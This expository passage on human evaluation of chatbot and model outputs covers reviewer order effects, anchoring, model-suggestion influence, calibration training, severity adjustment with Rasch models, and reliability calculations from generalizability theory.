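Experts aren't necessarily steady over longer periods. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into passages and labelled each passage with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's labels across the three rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had devised the labelling scheme. The scheme named the functions but didn't define them, and in two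 of the myths the expert often began the same function one step earlier or later. A detailed rubric might have produced much steadier results.

In principle, repeat ratings can help explain disagreement between reviewers. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that reviewers who are steady but disagree with one another probably have different views, while unsteady reviewers who disagree are probably dealing with ambiguous material or not taking enough care. This is sensible, but their own attempt to confirm it failed. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories did not predict how consistent the labels were. The test was weak, though, because the two researchers agreed poorly on the categories, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

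### The previous response

One identifiable cause of this unsteadiness is the order in which a reviewer reads the responses. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analysed existing scores of Spanish-to-English translations. At least 15 crowd workers had scored each batch of 100 translations in the same order, using a 100-point slider. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that would be almost a fifth of a point. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the same sequence.

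The 0.18 figure doesn't account for differences in the quality of the later translations. Mathur and colleagues also ran a regression that does. For the most reliable workers, it implies a gap of only about 0.07 between translations that follow a top-third score and those that follow a bottom-third score. But the regression measures quality by the workers' average score, which contains some of the same bias, so the true effect is probably between 0.07 and 0.18. Part of it may come from slow changes in a worker's generosity rather than from the previous translation, since these would also make the scores of neighbouring translations similar.

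The effect can also go the other way. In two tasks with only two possible answers, Mathur and colleagues found that workers tended to avoid repeating their previous answer. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) quotes a reviewer who noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, that people's judgements changed with the order of the items. Because the direction varies, an analyst can't apply one standard correction.

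One safeguard against order effects is to give each reviewer a separate random order. The previous response can still affect the next score, but the resulting errors differ between reviewers and tend to cancel out in a panel score. Mathur and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Separate orders can also make reviewers agree less, and the Estonian team suspected that this explained some of the differences between its reviewers.

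With only one reviewer, no other scores can cancel the errors in an individual response's score. Random order still helps when comparing systems if it mixes their responses together, because each system's responses then follow good and bad ones about equally often.

### The range of quality

Reviewers also adjust their scores to the range of quality they see. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with 187 sources of speech, mostly computer systems, that listeners had scored from 1 to 5 in one large test. They then asked new listeners to score only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11.

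In the original test, no listener gave any of the top 11 systems a score of 1, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. The score of the lowest-ranked of the 11 fell by 1.28 points, while the largest rise for any system in any of the new tests was 0.15. Listeners still used high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

This stretching of the scale can help reviewers separate similar systems. In the original test, only two pairs among the top 11 systems differed by more than chance would explain, compared with 25 in the new test. But a narrow range also makes scores hard to compare with those from other tests. A chatbot's average could fall from one quarter to the next just because the team had stopped including weaker systems in the batch. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that something like this happened to Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored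 4.53 in a 2018 paper and 3.01 in a 2022 one, although the tests differed in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

Cooper and Yamagishi varied the whole set of recordings, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first few. There is some evidence that reviewers settle into a scale as they work. Among the most reliable workers in the translation study, the influence of the previous score fell by about two thirds between the first third of a batch and the last third. Early scores are probably the least reliable. A team can reduce the problem by starting reviewers on a practice set that covers the full range of quality and doesn't count towards the results.

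A team can also include the same few responses, from very bad to very good, in every round. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier experiment in which listeners always heard the same examples, and their scores still shifted with the mix of other recordings in the test.

### Visible scores and anchor examples

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number or example on a rating. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh randomly assigned 77 crowd workers to different ways of rating chatbot replies for readability and coherence. The workers could choose any number, and some also saw a standard reply already scored 100. When workers rated both qualities on one screen, the mean rating was 72.9 for those who saw the standard reply and 58.9 for those who did not. When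 each quality had its own screen, the means were closer, at 69.0 and 61.3.

The standard reply also increased agreement in three of the four comparisons. For readability on the shared screen, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.92. A team that judged its process only by agreement would count this as a success, even though the standard reply had also raised the scores by 14 points.

It isn't clear how much of this was bias. On a scale with no fixed limits, a 60 has no particular meaning without a reference point, so the standard reply may have helped people understand the scale. The workers also saw the number and the text together, and Santhanam and colleagues could not tell which had affected them.

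Labelled anchor examples are meant to have this helpful effect. They are responses that a team has scored in advance and shows to every reviewer to demonstrate what a 2 or a 4 looks like. They rely on the same habit of comparison that causes anchoring, so poorly chosen examples can introduce a bias. A single excellent example may pull every score towards the top. If the set has an example at each point on the scale, with a written reason for each score, reviewers can look for the closest match. A team can test its set by giving half of its reviewers different examples with the same scores. If the two halves then score new responses differently on average, the choice of examples is affecting scores too much.

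Showing reviewers another person's score for the same response is harder to defend, because it suggests an answer instead of explaining the scale. Locking each reviewer's score before revealing any other, and saving later revisions separately, guards against this. Qiu and colleagues similarly collected overall scores before telling reviewers that they would have to judge meaning and form.

Locking scores has a drawback if it also stops reviewers from correcting their own early ones. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) notes that competition judges often have to work under this restriction, relying on their memory of earlier performances. Reviewers may have good reason to revise their first few scores once they have learned the range of quality, so the software could allow changes until just before it shows them someone else's score.

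### A model's suggestion

A suggestion from a language model can have a much larger effect. The main experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five crowd workers read each excerpt and chose which of 20 themes applied. A theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it.

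| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the human standard with the share of the standard's labels that the model also gave. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose by 0.32 because the people who set the standard had seen its answers.

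The workers appear to have kept paying attention. When they had suggestions, their failure rate on simple comprehension checks did not change significantly, they took no less time, and they felt more confident. But the way the suggestions appeared on the screen affected their choices. All five workers chose a suggested label 8% of the time when they had not seen the suggestion, and 38% of the time when the software had already highlighted it.

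GPT-4's suggestions clearly changed the labels. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while workers who had seen text suggestions applied it to 19. Schroeder and colleagues didn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes require interpretation and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that people had missed. Experts might be harder to sway than crowd workers.

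The same problem could easily arise with ratings. Suppose a team shows reviewers a model judge's score, asks them to correct it if needed, and then reports how closely the judge agrees with people. Much of that agreement may come from reviewers having seen the judge's score. They should rate the responses before seeing it. Schroeder and colleagues' comparison is a good test of the benefit of hiding suggestions, but they did not test letting people lock in an answer, see the suggestion and then revise their answer.

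### Knowing which system wrote the response

Reviewers may favour a system because they like it, or because their employer built it. Schroeder and colleagues told some workers that the suggestions came from AI, and those workers found them about as helpful as the other workers did. This is only weak evidence that a system's name doesn't affect its ratings. The workers were judging the source of advice and had no obvious stake in it, unlike a reviewer comparing their own company's chatbot with a rival's.

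Blinding takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even when nobody knows how large the bias would be without it. Teams should also shuffle the responses, as *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* advises, so that their position doesn't reveal which model wrote them.

Removing the model's name may not be enough, because models have recognisable habits. Qiu and colleagues also compared responses from 18 models using a similarity index. A value of 1 means that two models' responses are as alike as two responses from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs of responses. The average was 0.91 for overall meaning but only 0.12 for stock openings and 0.10 for stock closings, so a reviewer could probably learn to recognise some of the models after a few hundred responses. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this. A team could do so by asking reviewers to guess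 the source of each response after they have locked its score, and the blinding has failed if they guess much better than chance.

### Fatigue and changing criteria

Four of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees blamed some annotation mistakes on fatigue. The effect of fatigue is hard to measure because reviewers usually get more tired and more experienced at the same time. In the translation study, the previous score influenced the next one less towards the end of a batch of 100, so practice may have outweighed tiredness. Santhanam and colleagues' workers took 57 minutes on average, and the slower ones generally agreed with one another less than the faster ones did. Fatigue might explain this, but workers who found the task confusing would also have been slow and inconsistent. Neither study gives a usable estimate of how much tiredness changes a score.

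Teams can limit reviewer fatigue by keeping sessions short. Random order also keeps one system's responses from all coming at the end, when the reviewer may be tired. To check for fatigue, a team can repeat some early responses near the end of a session, without telling the reviewer, and see whether the scores have become lower, higher or more erratic.

Reviewers can also change their criteria as they read. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought repeats were particularly important for subjective tasks, because a person's understanding of the concept changes during the work. Suppose a reviewer scores 60 answers from a childcare chatbot before noticing that several link to a page that no longer exists, and then starts checking every link and taking off a point for a dead one. The new criterion is better, but the first 60 scores don't reflect it, so a system whose answers were mostly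 among those 60 has an unfair advantage.

Repeats would show that the scores had changed. The team should then add the rule about links to the rubric and have the reviewer score the first 60 answers again, rather than tell the reviewer to be more consistent. The team can avoid some of this work by having reviewers read a varied sample of responses before it settles the rubric.

Over longer periods, having reviewers score the same items again can distinguish a change in the reviewer from a change in the system. If Zhang and Esposito had hidden a few dozen of their March recordings among the August ones, the repeated scores would have helped to show whether their reviewers had become more generous.

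## Can reviewers be calibrated to one another?

Teams can bring reviewers' scores closer together by training reviewers before scoring starts, or by estimating afterwards how harsh each reviewer was and adjusting the scores. Both methods can make comparisons between systems fairer, but neither can establish that the shared standard is good.

### Training before scoring

Training usually starts with the rubric and some labelled anchor examples. Reviewers then score a practice batch alone, and everyone discusses the responses with the most disagreement. The discussion often exposes a gap in the rubric, such as whether a correct answer with a dead link deserves a 4. A second practice batch shows whether the discussion helped. It should contain new responses, because repeating the first batch would partly test memory.

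Some teams also set a qualification test and reject reviewers who don't match the known scores often enough. Short tests misjudge many reviewers. Suppose a test has 20 responses and the pass mark is 16 matches. A reviewer who would match 75% of the time in the long run has a 41% chance of passing, while one who would match 85% of the time has a 17% chance of failing.

The team can keep testing reviewers during the project by mixing seeded items, which are responses with known scores, unmarked into the ordinary work. As with hidden repeats, the direction of the misses matters as well as their number. If several good reviewers miss the same item in the same direction, the team should check the known score.

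Large educational testing companies train long-serving scorers in a similar way, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large differences in severity among them. AI projects often hire smaller, temporary groups with less training, so one or two unusual reviewers can affect the result more.

### What one programme cost and achieved

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures for a reviewer training programme. The study examined whether language models' replies to people seeking counselling take over thinking and decisions that they could manage alone. Three clinical experts wrote a manual covering 20 attributes, such as how directive a reply is and whether its empathy fits what the person said. Seven graduate students in clinical fields studied the manual, practised on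 pilot examples and attended calibration meetings.

| Stage | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 |
| Reviewer training and reliability workshops | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main scoring | 163 | $6,528 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 |

Preparation took a quarter of the hours and 38% of the money. In a test of the training, each reviewer made about 400 judgements, attended a workshop on the disagreements, and then made another 400. The table shows how often each reviewer matched the experts' consensus score.

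| Reviewer | Before the workshop | After the workshop | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues dropped reviewer 7. Average agreement among the other six reviewers rose from 74.2% to 78.8%, and the team concluded that the calibration worked.

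The workshop probably did help, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. There was no comparison group without the workshop, and according to the appendix, the two rounds used different material, so the second set may have been easier. With about 400 judgements per round, chance alone could easily move one reviewer's figure by three points. The final average leaves out the weakest reviewer and would have been only 77.4% with all seven. For six of the 20 attributes, certain neighbouring scores counted as a match, which raised agreement between pairs of reviewers from 69.3% to 75.6%.

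### Better judgement or more conformity?

The experts who set the consensus scores had also written the manual, so the 78.8% measures how well the reviewers learned the experts' rules. Some of those rules are conventions, such as scoring a reply that contains both an open and a closed question as an open question. Few reviewers would guess this rule, and learning it raises agreement whether or not it is a sensible way to judge counselling.

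Badawi and colleagues also report that the experts' score was the reviewers' most common choice, or tied for it, in 84.1% of cases. They take this as a sign that the experts' standard is not idiosyncratic, but the evidence is less convincing because the experts trained the reviewers. They acknowledge that they measured patterns in replies, not changes in the people who read them. Whether replies that score badly make people more dependent is still untested.

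Training can make scores more valid when reviewers disagree because they lack knowledge or skip steps. If reviewers learn to check the official guidance before scoring a childcare answer for accuracy, their scores should get closer to each other and to the correct score. But training can also spread a mistake. If an answer with the wrong tax deadline is labelled a 5 in a training example, every reviewer may learn to accept that deadline.

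To test whether training makes reviewers more accurate, a team can have them score answers before and after it, using answers whose correctness has been established separately. If the reviewers move closer to each other but no closer to the facts, the training has only made them more consistent. That consistency still has some value because it makes comparisons fairer between systems scored by different people. But a team that drops everyone who disagrees with its experts may lose the one person who notices what the experts overlooked.

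Likewise, a seeded item tests accuracy when its known score comes from a verified fact, and agreement with an expert when the score comes from that expert's opinion.

### Adjusting scores afterwards

Even trained reviewers differ in severity, so analysts often correct the scores statistically. Suppose reviewer A has scored system X, reviewer B has scored system Y, and both have scored the same 20 extra responses.

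| Reviewer | System scored | Average for that system | Average on the 20 shared responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | Y | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Reviewer A gives model X an average of 4.0 and reviewer B gives model Y an average of 3.4, so X appears to be better by 0.6. On the responses both reviewers rated, however, B scores 0.8 lower than A. Adding 0.8 to B's average for Y gives 4.2 on A's scale, which is 0.2 higher than X's average.

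Twenty shared responses give only a rough estimate of the gap between A's and B's scores. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.9 across responses, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. Y's adjusted average could then be anywhere from about 3.8 to 4.6, so it isn't clear which system is better. With 80 shared responses, the range would narrow to about 4.0 to 4.4. These ranges ignore the uncertainty in the averages for X and Y themselves.

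Without any shared responses, no correction would be possible here. Y might deserve 4.4 on A's scale, with B a full point harsher than A, or 3.0, with B 0.4 more generous. Both would produce the same 3.4, so there would be no way to calculate which is right. If a team had mixed both systems' responses and assigned them to the reviewers at random, the two reviewers' sets would be about equally good, and the difference between their overall averages would estimate the difference in severity. Zhang and Esposito's comparison of interview reviewers depended on a similar assumption.

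Centring is the simplest adjustment. It subtracts each reviewer's own average from each of their scores. A z-score also divides by the standard deviation of that reviewer's scores:

$$z=\frac{\text{score}-\text{reviewer's mean}}{\text{reviewer's standard deviation}}$$

Z-scores are still used for expert ratings of translations, for example in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). They help when a reviewer keeps to the middle of the scale, because dividing by a small standard deviation spreads the scores out, but the adjustment is crude. The cautious reviewer described earlier gave 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 to answers that others scored from 1 to 5. Converting these to z-scores gives the best answer 1.58, compared with 1.41 from the other reviewers, and leaves the three middle answers tied.

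Centring assumes that every reviewer received equally good responses on average, and z-scores also assume that the responses were equally varied. Both methods fail in the example of A and B. Each reviewer scored a different system, so either method gives X and Y an average of 0 and removes any real difference between them.

Normalising scores can also add error when each reviewer rates only a few items. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the quality of submissions has a standard deviation of one point and each reviewer gets six of them, the average quality of a reviewer's batch has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Centring removes these chance differences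 as if they were differences in severity. Unless reviewers' real severity varies by more than about 0.4, centring adds more error than it removes.

### Sharing responses across languages

Shared responses avoid most of these problems, but sometimes reviewers have no ordinary work in common. For example, people who judge translations into different languages rarely share work because few of them read both languages. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) describes a method in which all the evaluators also score a calibration set of 1,000 pairs of English texts, each with a machine translation into English and a human one. If the evaluators for one language average 3.3 on this set and the consensus is 3.0, the analyst subtracts 0.3 from that language's scores.

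A second fixed point allows the analyst to stretch the scale as well as shift it. The evaluators also score human translations into their own language, and the adjustment becomes

$$f(x)=\beta x+\alpha$$

If one group averages 3.2 on the calibration set and 4.2 on the human translations, while the consensus scores are 3.0 and 4.5, then a one-point difference in the group's scores corresponds to 1.5 points on the common scale. The slope β is therefore 1.5 and the intercept α is −1.8, so a machine translation system that the group scored at 3.8 gets an adjusted score of 3.9. The human translations are a less secure reference point than the calibration set, because using them assumes that they are equally good in every language.

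*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on a large multilingual translation project, compares several corrections of this type. One shrinks near the ends of the scale so that adjusted scores stay between 1 and 5. All of the corrections made the human scores correlate better with automated measures of translation quality, and none did much better than the others. This is mild evidence for using simple shifts, although automated measures are an imperfect guide to quality.

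### The many-facet Rasch model

With more than a few reviewers, an analyst can estimate everyone's severity at once using a regression with reviewer effects, which treats each score as the sum of the system's quality, the reviewer's usual deviation from the others, and an error. The regression can compare reviewers A and B even if they scored none of the same responses, as long as each scored some of the same responses as C. That indirect comparison combines the errors from comparing A with C and B with C.

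This regression still treats the points on the scale as equally spaced. It can also produce impossible results, such as turning a 5 from reviewer B into a 5.8. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by working with the chance of each score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

The left side compares the probability that response n gets a score of k from reviewer j on criterion i with the probability that it gets the next score down. The terms on the right are:

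- θ_n, the latent quality of the response.
- δ_i, the difficulty of the criterion. Responses find it harder to score well on a criterion with a high value.
- ρ_j, the severity of the reviewer.
- τ_jk, the threshold that this reviewer applies between scores k−1 and k.

Suppose a response has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a reviewer of average severity (0), the right side of the equation is 0.5. If that reviewer gives either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 62%. For a reviewer whose severity is 1, the right side is −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%. The software estimates all the terms by finding the values that make the observed scores most likely, and the estimates of θ are the adjusted quality measures.

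This version gives each reviewer separate thresholds, so it can also detect centrality. A reviewer whose thresholds are far apart gives extreme scores only to very good or very bad responses. Simpler versions use one set of thresholds for all reviewers, so they can't correct for this habit.

### A ranking that changed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to the seven-point ratings that OpenAI's 15 reviewers had given to news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, the human-written summaries supplied with the articles, and the first three sentences of each article.

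Of the summaries, 371 had scores from at least two reviewers. Weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skew, since most reviewers gave many 7s. Skew can't fully explain them, because although two reviewers gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, they were at least two points apart 22.6% of the time.

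In the model's estimates, three reviewers were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe reviewers, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others.

T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a Rasch-type model without reviewer terms, the human-feedback model moved up to second. After they added terms for reviewer severity and centrality, that model and a smaller one trained the same way ranked above T5, all the other models and the human-written summaries. They attribute this to severe scoring of the larger human-feedback model, and to reviewer 10 also keeping its scores near the middle. Models with no training in summarising stayed near the bottom throughout.

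The result shows that the order of the top few systems depends on the method of analysis, but it is weaker evidence that the final order is correct. Part of the change came from replacing averages with a threshold model, before any correction for reviewers. It is surprising that reviewer severity made so much difference, because most reviewers who took on an article scored all 19 summaries of it, which should have spread a harsh reviewer's effect fairly evenly across the systems.

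The way the models were fitted may explain this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the summarising system as a term in a single model but could not estimate it, so they fitted a separate model for each system. Each reviewer therefore had up to 19 severity estimates, and the average system had only about 330 ratings, or roughly 22 from each reviewer. With separate models, a reviewer who disliked one system's summaries can look the same as one who scored that system severely. The correction would then remove a real opinion about quality. The quality estimates from the 19 models may also not be on the same scale.

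Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge several of these limits. They call some estimates for individual reviewers noisy, say that four criteria make a short scale for such a model, and want more ratings on more criteria before anyone relies on the findings. They also suggest using the estimates to give reviewers specific feedback, which seems safer than using them to declare a new winner. A team could show reviewer 10 some responses that deserved a 7 and ask why the reviewer gave them a 5.

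### The same model for people and for model judges

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to the scores of eight people and another to those of 17 model judges. Both groups had scored the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. After adjustment for severity, the correlation between the two groups' estimates of quality was 0.37. It was 0.69 between just the three human experts and the seven largest model judges.

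They then measured how far the actual scores were from the scores the Rasch model predicted. Large gaps indicate that reviewers found a summary hard to judge consistently. The gaps for people and model judges were mostly large on different summaries, and even between the experts and the largest judges, the correlation was only 0.09. Model judges were least predictable on whether a summary was factually consistent with the article, while people were least predictable on coherence. The judges were all open models with at most 14 billion parameters, using a single prompt, so the leading models may behave differently.

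Even after this study's model adjusted for each summary's quality, each person's severity and each criterion's difficulty, a typical human score was still about 0.9 points away from its predicted value on a five-point scale. Adjusting for severity removes level noise, but most pattern noise remains.

Cong and colleagues also set the average severity to zero within each group, so a reviewer's severity is relative to the rest of that group. If every model judge had been a point harsher than every person, the difference would not have appeared in the two separate sets of severity estimates.

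### When the assumptions fail

Analysts who adjust scores usually assume that a reviewer is equally severe about everything. Suppose ten of the 20 responses that A and B shared were short and ten were long. B scored the short ones 1.4 points lower than A did but the long ones only 0.2 lower, an average gap of 0.8. If system Y writes only long answers, the right correction for Y is 0.2, which makes its adjusted average 3.6, below X's after all. The shared responses should therefore resemble the ones that need adjusting, and the analyst should check whether the gap between reviewers differs by length, topic or system.

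Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, used ratings of smells to test the assumption that a rater's severity is fixed. In their data, 100 people had each smelled ten of 58 substances and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each one was. Every set of ten included the same two substances, to link the groups of raters who smelled different sets. Mignemi and colleagues compared models by WAIC, which measures how well a model should predict new data and is lower for better models. A model with one fixed severity per person for each question had a WAIC of 11,159. Letting severity vary with the smell, and letting each smell score higher on some questions than others, reduced this to 9,660. Allowing for the order of the smells reduced it only slightly further, to 9,646.

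Part of the large improvement comes from the smells rather than the people, and taste in smells is more personal than judgements of factual accuracy. The assumption is probably less wrong when reviewers score a chatbot's answers with a detailed rubric. Even so, Zhang and Esposito found that one reviewer was much harsher than another about delays but slightly more lenient about critical failures.

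The people in the smell study also became better at telling the smells apart as they went along. The model's index of this ability rose from 0.86 for the first smell to about 1.10 for the eighth and ninth. Adjusting scores for severity doesn't correct for this change, so a practice batch is useful even if the team plans to make that adjustment. Some people's scores also seemed to depend heavily on the previous smell, but those estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

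The Rasch model also assumes that the criteria all reflect one underlying quality. If accuracy and warmth are separate qualities and reviewers weight them differently, a single severity figure can't put their scores on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this assumption and found that scores on the four criteria tended to rise and fall together. But a halo effect can produce the same pattern even when the qualities are separate.

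Finally, the way a team assigns work can distort centred scores. If senior reviewers get the difficult cases, centring will make those cases look better than they are. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues describe how they planned for this when collecting the ratings that Sachdeva and Boudol later used. Each crowd worker scored 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set. Kennedy and colleagues drew the other 20 from small groups of comments, each chosen to range from supportive to hateful, and placed each group at random in four different batches. Workers therefore saw a similar range of comments and were linked through the comments they shared.

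### If nobody knows how reviewers use the scale

Wang and Shah ask what an analyst can still learn if reviewers distort the scale in any way, as long as each gives a better response a higher score. For example, one reviewer might score two responses 2 and 3, while another scores them 1 and 9.

One reviewer's scores can be compared with each other even if that reviewer uses the scale in an unusual way. If A gives X a 3 and Y a 4, A judged Y better. Comparing scores from different reviewers is much harder. Suppose two reviewers each score a different one of two responses, assigned at random. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule for choosing the better response is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. For example, choosing the response with the higher score fails if one reviewer always scores above the other, because the rule then picks whichever response was assigned to the more lenient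 reviewer.

When each response goes to a separate group of reviewers, comparing the groups' mean or median scores can be no better than guessing in the worst case, however large the groups are.

Surprisingly, a rule that includes some randomness does always beat guessing. It chooses the higher-scored response with a probability that increases with the gap between the scores. One version is

$$P(\text{choose the higher score})=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d}{1+d}\right)$$

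where d is the gap. Suppose a harsh reviewer would give the worse response a 1 and the better one a 2, while a lenient reviewer would give them a 4 and a 5. If the lenient reviewer gets the better response, the scores are 5 and 1, and the rule is right 90% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse response, the scores are 4 and 2, and the rule is right only 17% of the time. Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 53% of the time overall. It works because the gap is wider when the lenient reviewer has the better response.

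The rule's advantage is tiny, and it performs badly when reviewers are well calibrated. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations of that case, it chose correctly about 62% of the time, while picking the higher score would have been right every time. This makes it unsuitable for choosing a chatbot. The proof also requires a strictly higher score for a better response, which a five-point scale can't provide when two responses are close in quality, and it assumes that reviewers agree about which response is better.

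It helps to have every reviewer score responses from both systems, so that the analyst can compare the systems within each reviewer's scores.

### Which reviewer is right?

Analysts can adjust scores to estimate how strict reviewers are relative to each other, but the adjustment can't show which reviewer has the right standard. In the example of A and B, the analyst could convert Y's scores to A's scale, where Y leads X by 4.2 to 4.0, or convert X's scores to B's scale, where Y leads by 3.4 to 3.2. Y leads by 0.2 either way, but if a system needs an average of 4.0 before release, both systems pass on A's scale and fail on B's. The organisation has to decide which standard to apply.

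A group of reviewers can also share a mistake, as in the earlier example of the tax deadline. The usual Rasch model takes the group's average severity as its zero point. If three of four reviewers keep missing a type of factual error that the fourth catches, the model will estimate that the fourth is severe and adjust that reviewer's scores upwards. Before adjusting for severity, a team should therefore read some of the responses that its harshest reviewer marked down and check whether the faults are real.

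## How many reviewers and how many responses does a result need?

A team collecting 500 ratings of a chatbot's answers could have one reviewer score 500 answers, five reviewers score the same 100 answers, or five reviewers score 100 different answers each. The first plan can easily leave twice as much error in the chatbot's average score as either of the others.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

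Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, helps teams choose between such plans. It divides the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source. If every reviewer scores every response once, there are three:

- σ²_response is the variation in quality between responses, as an average over all the reviewers the team might have hired would show it.
- σ²_reviewer is the variation in severity between reviewers.
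- σ²_residual covers the pattern noise described earlier, which statisticians call the interaction between reviewers and responses, plus everything else, such as a careless click.

The theory has two measures of error. Relative error leaves out severity and is the right one for ranking responses, while absolute error includes it and is needed when each response has to reach a pass mark. When k reviewers score every response, the variances of these errors in a response's average score are

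$$\sigma^2_{\text{relative}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{k}\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{absolute}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reviewer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{k}$$

The reliability of the average is σ²_response divided by the sum of σ²_response and the relevant error. With one reviewer, this formula gives the two versions of the intraclass correlation described earlier.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated scores from three raters for 120 written requests by learners of English. The variance components are 0.871 for requests, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the residual. For ranking the requests, the reliability is 0.69 for one rater's scores and 0.87 for the average of three. For judging them against a fixed standard, the reliabilities are 0.62 and 0.83.

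Generalizability theory can also handle other sources of error, such as the choice of task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to writing by 30 students of Chinese, who each did four tasks. Human raters scored the writing more reliably overall than language models did. Hiring more raters would not remove the error that comes from using only four tasks.

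### Averaging several reviewers

A team that knows the reliability of one reviewer's scores, ρ₁, can predict the reliability of an average of k reviewers with the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

The first few extra reviewers improve reliability the most. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.50, two together have 0.67, three have 0.75, five have 0.83 and ten have 0.91.

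Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on real ratings. They had crowd workers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs in two rounds, collecting 13 ratings per pair in each round. The reliability between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula predicts 0.946 from the single-rating figure, which is very close to the measured value. It works only for averages, though, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. Like the agreement statistics, the formula can't detect a mistake that all the reviewers share.

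Scores can be unreliable for single responses and still be good enough for comparing systems. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), 60 crowd workers scored the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 7. The summaries came from four computer systems and from human writers, and three workers scored each one. Agreement between workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. But when Steen and Markert split the scores into halves that shared no workers or articles, the average scores of the five sources correlated at 0.96 between the halves. The sources differed a lot in quality, with averages from 3.5 to 5.3, so sources closer in quality would have been harder to rank consistently.

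### The error in one system's average

A system's average score has a standard error, which is the typical distance between this average and the one the team would get from unlimited responses and reviewers. If n responses each get a score from all k reviewers, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reviewer}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nk}}$$

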